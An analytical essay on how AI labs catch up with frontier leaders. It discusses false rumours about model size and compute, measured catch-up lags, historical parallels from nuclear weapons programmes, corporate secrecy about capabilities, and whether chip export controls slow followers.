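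Other people downloaded the weights but could not reproduce the scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the public version did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 model. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and offered some testers a private version. It did better, but outsiders could not inspect the model behind it. Within a week of the launch he apologised for getting ahead of himself. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, reported that he had reproduced most of the scores. He lowered two of them, blaming a bug in his testing code.

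A follower who believed the Reflection announcement would have concluded that a small team could reach the frontier by training an existing model on a modest set of examples. In the search model, a company that is wrongly sure one of its ten approaches works spends $200 million finding out that none does. The Reflection announcement did far less harm because checking it took a few days and little money.

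The Reflection announcement was also partly right by accident. A week later OpenAI showed that a model could learn to catch its own mistakes and become much better at mathematics, so a follower who had started work on self-correction because of Reflection would have chosen a good direction for a bad reason. Someone who had just watched Reflection fail could have made the opposite mistake and reasonably doubted the next claim of the same kind. OpenAI's reputation and the immediate availability of o1-preview made that doubt easier to overcome.

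### Wrong figures for size and compute

The most famous false figure in AI is probably the 100 trillion parameters attributed to GPT-4. In August 2021 Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, as saying he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would be about that size and was several years away. By early 2023, social media users were sharing a picture of GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Altman dismissed the figure in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March without stating its size, and the best-known later leak gave a figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters.

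A follower who took the rumour seriously would have had no realistic chance of building the model. Its weights alone would fill about 200 terabytes, the combined memory of 2,500 of Nvidia's largest A100 chips. Training it on only as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 570 times GPT-3's compute. By the scaling rule that DeepMind published in 2022, a model that large would also have needed far more text to be worth building.

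A figure for GPT-3.5 may have erred in the other direction. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a paper on generating code that listed the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Many readers took this for an accidental disclosure because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the model and had taken the number from a Forbes article without citing it. The paper therefore added no evidence for the figure. The figure could still be roughly right, since OpenAI had sharply cut the price of using the model in March 2023, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

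Outsiders have also overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as one of the first models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. According to his later correction, reproduced in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that the model was below that level and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40 per cent of full speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, while $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mollick's figure may therefore have been several times too high.

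In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. This may partly explain the overestimates, because anyone who infers compute from a model's abilities using last year's efficiency will get too high a figure.

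The statement covers only "most" models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this could exclude the largest, such as Mythos and Fable. Followers would care most about those models. Anthropic has not given a figure for each model, so outsiders can't check whether the largest are exceptions.

Companies seldom correct such estimates. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, and a leader that leaves an overestimate uncorrected may discourage some competitors without having to lie. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that disclosing Claude's training compute would hurt the company competitively, but thought the subject too important to keep secret.

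### How a wrong cost could change what followers do

The search model gives a rough idea of the harm. Suppose the capability is worth $400 million to a follower, the search costs $110 million on average, and execution really costs $100 million. The follower should go ahead, with an expected profit of $190 million. If it believes a rumour that execution costs $300 million, it expects to lose $10 million and stays out. The rumour has then cost it $190 million in expected profit, which its accounts won't record as a loss.

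Underestimating the cost hurts a follower later, after it has started. A follower that believes execution costs $100 million when it really costs $500 million will pay for the search, discover the true cost and stop, losing $110 million on average. People can at least study the failed project, which isn't possible when a company never starts.

An overestimate can also mislead a follower that does go ahead. A company that thinks a leader won by using ten times as much compute will try to buy more chips, when better data or a better training method might have been cheaper. Some followers of GPT-3 advertised models that had more parameters but performed no better. An overestimate could also be useful, if a frightening figure helps a laboratory get a larger budget.

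No follower is known to have decided against competing because of the rumour about GPT-4. The closest historical parallel is the German estimate that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, an error large enough to make a feasible project look impossible.

### An accurate leak that was hard to use

Some leaks are accurate. In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published an article by the journalist Karen Hao, whose sources described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data with a very large amount of computing power. A small team had started on it, and OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

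Almost 11 months later, on 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model with 12 billion parameters that produced images from written descriptions. The article's description fits DALL-E well, but it also fits CLIP, a model for matching images with captions that OpenAI announced the same day, and later models that accept pictures as well as text. The article may have described a broad programme that produced all of these.

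A competitor who read the article could have learned that OpenAI was combining images and text on a large scale, but not what the system would do, whether it worked, or how OpenAI was training it. Many laboratories were already interested in combining the two, so the news was mostly about OpenAI's priorities. The description was accurate partly because it was vague enough to cover several outcomes, which also meant that it ruled out few approaches.

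### Which clues were reliable, and what the others cost

The best clues about o1 came from its own output. Anyone could read the eight chains of thought and see that each was a single text in which o1 corrected itself as it went along. Zeng and colleagues used them to reach a sound conclusion about how o1 answered questions, but they had no such evidence for their theory of how it was trained, and OpenAI has never confirmed that theory. The facts about OpenAI's staff and publications were also true, but they were evidence of what the company had tried or might try. A laboratory abandons many ideas, and the people who worked on them often move to the project that succeeds. Hunter Lightman, for example, led the study of step grades and later helped present o1.

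How easily followers could check a claim also mattered. People tested Reflection's weights within days, but nobody outside OpenAI could count GPT-4's parameters. Repetition then made a guess look independently confirmed, as when the figure from Forbes reappeared in a Microsoft paper.

Nobody can say with much confidence how much time or money followers lost. DeepSeek doesn't report when it tried step rewards and tree search or how much compute it spent on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* explains that such a record is hard to recover later because published papers usually leave out failed attempts and people often misremember their own reasoning. Logs and dated code can show the order of the work, but they can't confirm the reasons for it. Even with DeepSeek's complete logs, it would be hard to separate the influence of the Q* rumour from that of AlphaGo.

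The academic teams probably lost little. Qin and colleagues' first report covers less than four weeks of work on a small model. The teams might have failed even with the right method, because DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning at first produced no meaningful improvement in models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. But the Hong Kong group got good results from a 7-billion-parameter model in January 2025, so a small team could have made faster progress with better information.

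DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the announcement led DeepSeek to try the two approaches before that release, they delayed the company by less than ten weeks. If DeepSeek tried them before the announcement, the announcement wasn't the reason. There is no such limit on the delay for companies that followed the theory, failed and never published anything, and a wrong clue would have hurt those companies most.

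## How large the saving is when the cases are compared

Companies that followed a wrong clue and gave up privately left no record, so any comparison covers mostly followers who succeeded. The table has two rows for GPT-3 because DeepMind and Meta followed it in very different ways.

| Leader and follower | What the leader showed | Clues and artefacts | Follower's head start | Catch-up lag | Cost compared with the leader's | Strongest rival explanation |
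|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet atomic bombs | A working weapon | Official history, stolen design | Small project since 1943 | 4 years | Unknown | Espionage, and fear of an American monopoly |
| American and French hydrogen bombs | A working weapon | Size and power of American weapons, late British hint | Fission bomb since 1960 | 15.8 years | Unknown | Government wanted other weapons first |
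| AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold | Accuracy close to laboratory experiments | Talk with five main ideas | Next-best method in the field | 5.5 to 7.5 months, with lower accuracy | About half the training compute | The ideas were already spreading |
| GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher | Large gains from scale | Published method and settings | Already scaling up its models | 7 months, to the end of training | Unknown | Work already under way |
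| GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B | Large gains from scale | The same, plus two years of public software | Chips and experienced staff | 23 months, probably with a weaker model | A quarter to a seventh, for the final run | Newer chips |
| ChatGPT and Google's Bard | Public demand | Method published earlier | A working chatbot | Under 4 months | Unknown | Google was close to launching anyway |
| o1 and DeepSeek's R1 | Large gains in mathematics | Name of the method, eight examples | Training algorithm, efficient base model | 4 months | About a tenth of the training compute (a guess) | Parallel work |
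| Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 | Reliable work on long coding tasks | The model's outputs | Models built for agents | 4.8 months | Unknown | Training on Claude's outputs |

The lag depends more on what the follower already had than on how much the leader revealed. Meta had GPT-3's settings and needed 23 months, while DeepSeek had only the outline of o1's method and needed four months. DeepSeek was faster because it already had a suitable algorithm and was finishing a good base model. The known cost ratios compare training compute or final training runs, which are mostly execution costs, so they don't measure a saving on search either.

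### What imitators save in other industries

Economists have measured the saving more directly for ordinary products. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long, as Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Both figures cover the work from applied research to building the plant and launching the product, so they include search and execution.

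Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the original had cost. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from making related products and had not disclosed it in its patents. The companies' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11 per cent, though in prescription drugs it was about 30 per cent. Without a patent, a competitor could often work out a new drug's composition cheaply and quickly.

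Some of the data are the innovators' estimates, because 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet. Imitators could also generally buy the product and study it, so the 35 per cent saving reflects what they learned from the product as well as the knowledge that it could exist. On the other hand, the comparison includes only products that reached the market and leaves out abandoned projects. In the search model, fruitless projects accounted for the whole difference between $710 million and $110 million. Mansfield's average could therefore overstate or understate the saving from an existence proof alone. It does suggest that a follower with a finished product to study usually saves far less than Hassabis's factor of a hundred.

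### How far behind the followers are in AI

In AI, researchers have measured lags more often than costs. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to scaling01, the index estimates each model's overall ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests.

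The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of the same idea. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, CAISI (2026) assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI measured China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the best American model was no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

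For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average. Its October 2025 estimate, covering the period since January 2023, was three months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between the four-month lag and the seven-month lag for Chinese models comes largely from the methods and the periods. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have a higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, eight points take about seven months.

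The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported in April 2026. CAISI found a lag of about eight months on nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance. V4 Pro did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions, scoring 90 per cent against 96, but on a private programming test that CAISI had built, it scored 44 per cent against 78. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to public tests or simply reported the tests that suited it, and CAISI's results don't show which.

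Other estimates vary in the same way. scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), but a small difference in scores can still take months to close. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It cautions that these results don't extend to other abilities.

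All these figures measure the time since the leader had the follower's present ability, which is how long the follower took to match an older model. scaling01 also estimated how long it would take to match the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Zhipu gave lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months, with both companies matching it in late December 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

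### Whether followers are getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, claim that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open model took in each to pass an early closed leader. They don't state the lag for the first era, but it is nearly 17 months counting from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

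| Era | Closed model | Open model that passed it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Nearly 17 |
| Reasoning | o1 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

Cloutier and colleagues used new benchmarks for each era because models eventually score too well on old tests for the results to tell them apart. For each test, they set the era's best score to 100 and scaled the others to match, then averaged across tests with equal weights. They did most of the testing themselves and ran the open models on the software and hardware of the time, which makes the comparison more consistent than one based on companies' own reports.

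The trend still depends heavily on a few choices. According to Mistral's own tests, its open model had matched GPT-3.5 by December 2023, which would cut the first lag to about nine months. The original R1 matched o1 in mathematics after four months, half the lag given in the table. With those two figures, the lags would be nine, four and about five months, which is not a steady halving. Even in the table, the drop from 8.5 months to six is well short of halving. Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste, and admit that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

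SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in reporting a simple trend that bears on the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. The article advertises its paid financial model of the two companies, and only subscribers can read its forecast of the gap. The measurements could still be right, but four catch-ups are too few to establish a law.

### Why the lag is not the saving

Suppose a company is eight months into a twelve-month project when a rival announces the same capability. It finishes four months later, as planned, so its lag is four months and the announcement has saved it no time. Without the announcement, a second company would have started work on the capability three years later. Instead it starts at once and takes 18 months. Its lag is more than four times as long, but the announcement has brought its product forward by three years.

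Several things besides the demonstration can produce a short lag: parallel work like the first company's, cheaper chips, published methods, staff hired from the leader, training on the leader's outputs, and a model tuned to the tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities reach models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year. Knowing that an ability exists can explain little of that speed, since some of those small models come from companies that already have the ability.

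The leader's release date also affects the measured lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A rival that finished an equal model on the day of GPT-4's release would have seemed to have no lag, despite being seven months behind. Followers also hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the measured lag can be too short or too long.

A better measure is the time the follower would have taken without the demonstration. Three of the cases allow a rough estimate:

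- DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought such work forward by six months, so the lag would otherwise have been 13. The saving is 46 per cent.
- Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. On the more generous reading of Pichai's remarks, it would otherwise have taken nine, a saving of nearly 60 per cent.
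- Baker's laboratory published RoseTTAFold seven and a half months after the AlphaFold 2 talk. AlQuraishi's earlier forecast implied a wait of about 25 months, which gives a saving of 70 per cent.

Each figure relies on one person's judgement, and the last two could easily be too high. They are also measured from the leader's announcement, when the follower had already done much of the work. DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after October 2019. Measured from then, it took about 14 months instead of 20, a saving of 30 per cent. This equals Mansfield's average saving in time, but probably by luck, because the figures are so uncertain.

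### The "four minute mile" argument

In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and other runners soon did it too. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls it a "four minute mile" effect when one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. He thinks such effects are real, and cites the followers of AlphaFold 2 and o1. But he doubts that they are strong enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

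Ho's main point is that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more. Large laboratories also copy, by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring researchers from smaller organisations. If the rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models in two weeks is true, a company with plenty of compute followed very quickly. Ho also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when others working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 per cent. He concedes that this isn't directly comparable, but the effect looks too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

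His other evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated imply that for every dollar of compute OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, it spent about $9.40 on other research and development, compared with about $7.10 for Zhipu and $3.40 for MiniMax. Including the final run, OpenAI's total per dollar of final runs was 1.3 times Zhipu's and 2.4 times MiniMax's. Even if following explained the whole difference, the saving would be a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, far less than ten.

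This test has a serious weakness, because a company with a fixed budget may spend whatever it saves on its own experiments. If MiniMax learned from a competitor that one approach worked and used the spare chips to test another, its accounts would show no saving. The shares measure what followers spent, which may differ from what they needed to spend to catch up.

Followers lag the leaders by less than their budgets would predict, which suggests that they get a lot of help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, a company with a tenth of its budget is spending what OpenAI spent about 25 months ago. Zhipu's budget in 2025 was smaller still, but its GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests after six months. Budgets are a crude guide to ability, partly because much of OpenAI's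 spending goes on serving customers, but a gap of a year and a half between the expected and actual lags is hard to dismiss. Ho would attribute a good part of it to training on the leaders' outputs, which he thinks could cut the compute needed several-fold. Published methods must account for some of the rest, and nobody has measured how much is due to the existence proof.

Ho's argument also leaves out companies that would not have entered the race without a demonstration. He compares laboratories that have already decided to compete, but in the search model a demonstration helps most by getting a project started. Four of the companies that followed ChatGPT did not exist when it came out. Ho is probably right that existence proofs can't put a company with a tenth of the compute in the lead, but they could still greatly help a company content to stay a few months behind, or one deciding whether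 to start.

### Which saving the cases support best

Of the three savings people usually have in mind, the evidence is best for investment. After Hiroshima, the Soviet project grew from about 1,000 people to several hundred thousand. In the year after ChatGPT's launch, private investment in generative AI rose more than eightfold. GPT-3 gave DeepMind's managers a push, according to one researcher there. Scientists learned least from the demonstration in the Soviet and ChatGPT cases, because Kurchatov already had the spies' reports and OpenAI had already published its method, so the change in funding is easier to attribute to the demonstration. But funders were responding mainly to the capability's worth, and knowing that a capability is feasible can do little by itself to increase funding. French officials knew for years that a hydrogen bomb would work and still preferred to buy other weapons.

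The cases also support a saving on search, but most of the saving that can be observed came from clues. Baker's team tried combinations of five ideas because DeepMind had named them. Knowing only that the problem had a solution would have given the team a reason to keep looking, and may have given DeepSeek the same reason after its first small reasoning models failed. Such persistence is plausible, and it has a high value in the search model, but no company has published the records that would show it.

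The evidence on hiring is the weakest. ChatGPT gave companies a reason to compete for the people who knew the method, but OpenAI had already published their names. DeepSeek also succeeded without recruiting from a leader.

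## Hiding a capability, and what catch-up says about chip controls

If a demonstration persuades a rival's funders to pay, the leader has a reason to keep it secret. Americans argued about this after Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1945, Time magazine quoted a group of former Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago who said the bomb's greatest secret had been that it was possible. They expected other countries to need two to five years, and the Soviet Union took four. But they also said the Smyth Report had revealed "the most essential secret" by describing how a bomb could be developed, so they didn't think its feasibility was the only secret.

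Vannevar Bush, however, wrote to President Truman that September that the secret lay mainly in the bomb's construction and the manufacturing processes. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the letter in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Wellerstein holds a similar view, and told D'Agostino (2021) that written information is rarely enough by itself because a country also needs skilled people and a huge infrastructure.

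The hydrogen bomb offers some support. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland published its basic design, which he had worked out without access to classified documents. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, points out that no new country built one during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. But most countries without a hydrogen bomb also lacked the fission bomb needed to set one off. France did have fission bombs, and its search for the design idea still took fifteen months, so secrecy about a method can slow a follower that has nearly everything else.

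In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the American strategist Brodie agreed that Hiroshima had revealed the most important single secret, the bomb's existence. But he objected when scientists concluded that there was nothing left to protect. They said the Russians would have the bomb sooner or later, and he replied that the difference between sooner and later could matter a great deal politically. He thought a rival who knows only that a weapon exists is still a long way from knowing how to produce it.

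### When silence gives the secret away

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), describes how an idea can be dangerous without any details. It distinguishes a data hazard, such as a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb, from an idea hazard, such as the general idea of using fission in a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea, and a demonstration that it works makes a successful copy more likely. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which someone draws attention to a powerful possibility that people could already have read about. OpenAI did this for investors when it launched ChatGPT.

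Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Flerov drew that conclusion in 1942 from the absence of fission papers in American physics journals.

That silence had been hard to arrange. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing work on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, reluctantly held back his results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published some of its own and refused to stop. The French doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing funding for nuclear power if they lost the credit. Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940. Competing AI companies would face the same problem, because a company that keeps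 quiet gains little if another one publishes.

Censors can also confirm a secret by asking for its removal. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how nine physicists in Pennsylvania who had not worked on the atomic bomb wrote a book about it from public sources. Their draft described implosion, which was still secret. Officials at Los Alamos realised that asking for a precise deletion would confirm the guess, but General Groves still insisted on removing the section on bomb design. The government kept the idea of implosion classified until 1951, two years after the Soviet Union had tested an implosion bomb.

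### How long AI companies have waited

AI companies have often held finished models back for months, though keeping rivals in the dark was seldom the only reason.

| Model | End of training | First public announcement | Time between them | Deliberate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 (best guess) | May 2020 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months | 9 months |
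| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 218 days | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview | Mid-February 2026 (assumed) | April 2026 | About 7 weeks | Unknown |

The estimates of deliberate delay come from Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities. He measured each delay from the date when the paper would have been ready if the company had written it as soon as possible. He thinks both companies delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that the delays probably slowed followers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. DeepMind's delay hid less of an existence proof than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's result was surprising, while DeepMind's was a better version of something its rivals had already seen.

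OpenAI launched ChatGPT while it was holding GPT-4 back. Followers could see how popular a weaker model was, but not what GPT-4 could do, and the false rumour that it had 100 trillion parameters spread during the wait. OpenAI probably spent some of the 218 days it held GPT-4 back on safety testing, so not all of that period should count as concealment.

Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed what Mythos could do but restricted access to it. News of the model leaked by accident on 26 March 2026, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. If training ended in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the model's existence was secret for less than six weeks. Anthropic then said publicly that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, but gave only about 50 organisations access so that the software industry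 would have time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The restriction had gaps because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic added safeguards that pass some queries to an older model, but still didn't disclose the new model's size, training data or methods.

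Anthropic reportedly expected other laboratories to match Mythos's hacking ability within six to 18 months (AlgeriaTech, *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*, 2026). Nobody outside those laboratories knows whether Anthropic's announcement made them work faster. The announcement gave defenders some warning, but if it did speed up other laboratories, it also brought the next such model closer.

### What hiding a model costs

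Suppose a rival needs eight months to match a model after first seeing it. A leader that launches at once has eight months without competition. If it waits half a year to launch, it still gets eight months, but starts earning half a year later. Waiting helps only if the leader uses the time well, for instance to fix security flaws or build the next model. Meanwhile, another developer may build a similar model independently, which Cottier thought would have taken about six months in GPT-3's case.

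Hiding a capability also makes it harder to use. During the Second World War the United States had a fuze that exploded a shell when it came near its target. For almost two years, Brodie writes, only ships at sea could use it, because the enemy could not recover shells that fell in the water. The army did without it in land battles until December 1944. Brodie thought the restriction was probably justified, because German gunners could have used the fuze against American bombers. An AI company has less of this problem, because it can use a hidden model in its own research without showing it to outsiders.

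Hiding a capability also prevents outsiders from testing it. Brodie gives the example of Asdic, a British device for detecting submarines. Its secrecy prevented general discussion of its limitations, and Britain relied on it too much and built too few escort ships. The 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos could at least find some of its weaknesses.

The public loses information as well. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that secrecy had discouraged debate about nuclear weapons and contributed to the enormous American stockpile. Brodie was less worried, arguing that Congress and the public mostly lacked the strategic knowledge to interpret secret figures. His argument is weaker for AI because a new model can affect people's jobs and computer security within months. A government also can't respond to a model it doesn't know about. According to Build Fast with AI, the Mythos announcement prompted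 the Trump administration to consider overseeing advanced models before their release.

Bostrom also warns that secrets may leak faster as a leader's advantage grows, so racing further ahead might only speed up both sides. He suggests that a dominant country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. An AI company with several close competitors can't easily follow that advice. A short delay to fix systems that a model could attack seems worthwhile, but the case for hiding an ordinary product for long is weak.

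### Why a cheap copy doesn't show that chip controls fail

A government can also try to slow followers by limiting their access to materials. According to Shapin's review of Wellerstein's book, Wellerstein considers export controls on hard-to-make components a better way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than secrecy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When a Chinese company matches an American model on a small reported budget, some people conclude that these controls have failed.

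DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example. Its published cost of $294,000 covered only the last part of training, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even from a complete figure, because a follower's costs don't include the leader's failed searches. In the search model, leaders spend $710 million on search for each success, counting fruitless searches, and another $100 million on execution. A follower with a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time spends $50 million on search and $100 million on execution. Suppose all of this money buys compute, and export controls double the price the follower pays.

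| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' cost per success | $810 million | $810 million |
| Follower's cost | $150 million | $300 million |
| Follower's cost as a share of the leaders' | 19% | 37% |

The controls doubled the follower's costs, but someone who saw only that it had paid 37 per cent as much as the leader might call them useless. At the ordinary price, the extra $150 million would have paid for seven more tests, which the follower could have used to look for something nobody had built. The price of a copy doesn't measure the cost of leading or what the follower would have done with more chips.

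The timing of R1 is another reason for caution. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. The American government banned those chips in October 2023, 15 months before R1 came out. Chips that a company already owns keep working after a ban, so R1 is weak evidence of how Chinese companies would manage once those chips were out of date. The controls may be failing anyway, perhaps because companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad, but a count of the chips they use would be much better evidence of that than the price of a copied model.

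### Why it doesn't show that they work

Supporters of the controls can make the opposite mistake by concluding that the controls must be holding Chinese companies back because those companies can follow cheaply only when American companies lead. Companies fall behind for many reasons. Google had plenty of chips in July 2026 and still trailed the best Chinese models on one widely used index.

Following may also be enough for the rival. Around 1900, Brodie writes, Admiral Tirpitz refused to spend German money on experimental submarines and left the experiments to richer countries. Six other navies had about 200 submarines between them when Germany had none. Tirpitz approved the first purchase in 1905, after the German company Krupp had built a useful model for Russia. Germany lost little by waiting, since its first submarine was as good as any of its day.

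A Chinese company that mainly wants foreign customers may be in a similar position. Anyone can run an open-weight model, including on chips that China can't buy. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs such models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Export controls don't limit that use, but they could limit how many people a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres. Cottier estimated in 2022 that the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would need only about a fifth as much spending on compute as developing it. Coding agents, however, need far more computation for each user.

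For some purposes, a few months matter a great deal. A country that gets Mythos's hacking ability half a year late may find that its targets have already repaired the flaws. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead could also grow. Cottier thought compute was the best input to restrict because he expected it to stay important and to be easier for governments to control than data or ideas, though he wasn't very confident. Groves had similar hopes for restricting uranium, but they failed because Stalin was willing to do almost anything to get it. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than ore, but China may also be willing to do a great deal to get them.

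### Evidence that would help

Experiment budgets would be better evidence of whether chip controls are limiting a company than the price of its final training run. If the controls are limiting it, the company should be cancelling or shrinking experiments it could afford at normal chip prices. The known spending shares of MiniMax and Zhipu don't show how many experiments they gave up, or whether the reason was a lack of chips or a lack of money. Records of internal requests for computing time, with the reasons for each refusal, would show both.

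Developers' statements about compute can help, but they need checking. A company may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a weak model, and one with smuggled chips has a reason to understate what it owns. A company's statements are more convincing when they match its electricity use, its chip purchases and the prices it pays to rent computing time.

Researchers could also compare lags before and after a change in the rules. They would have to allow for stockpiles, such as the $5 billion of chips that Chinese companies ordered in 2023, and for anything else that changed at the same time, such as leaders making their outputs harder to collect. Comparing Chinese companies with followers elsewhere would help. If the Chinese lag grew by three months after a new rule and the lag of European companies with free access to chips grew by two, only about one month would probably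 be due to the rule. The rule's effect should also be larger for capabilities that need huge amounts of compute than for those a follower can get with little compute through distillation.

Relaxing the chip controls would provide another test. If Chinese companies then used the extra chips to demonstrate important capabilities before anyone else, the controls had probably been keeping them from leading. If they still released the same kinds of models with about the same lag, a chip shortage had probably not been the main thing holding them back.
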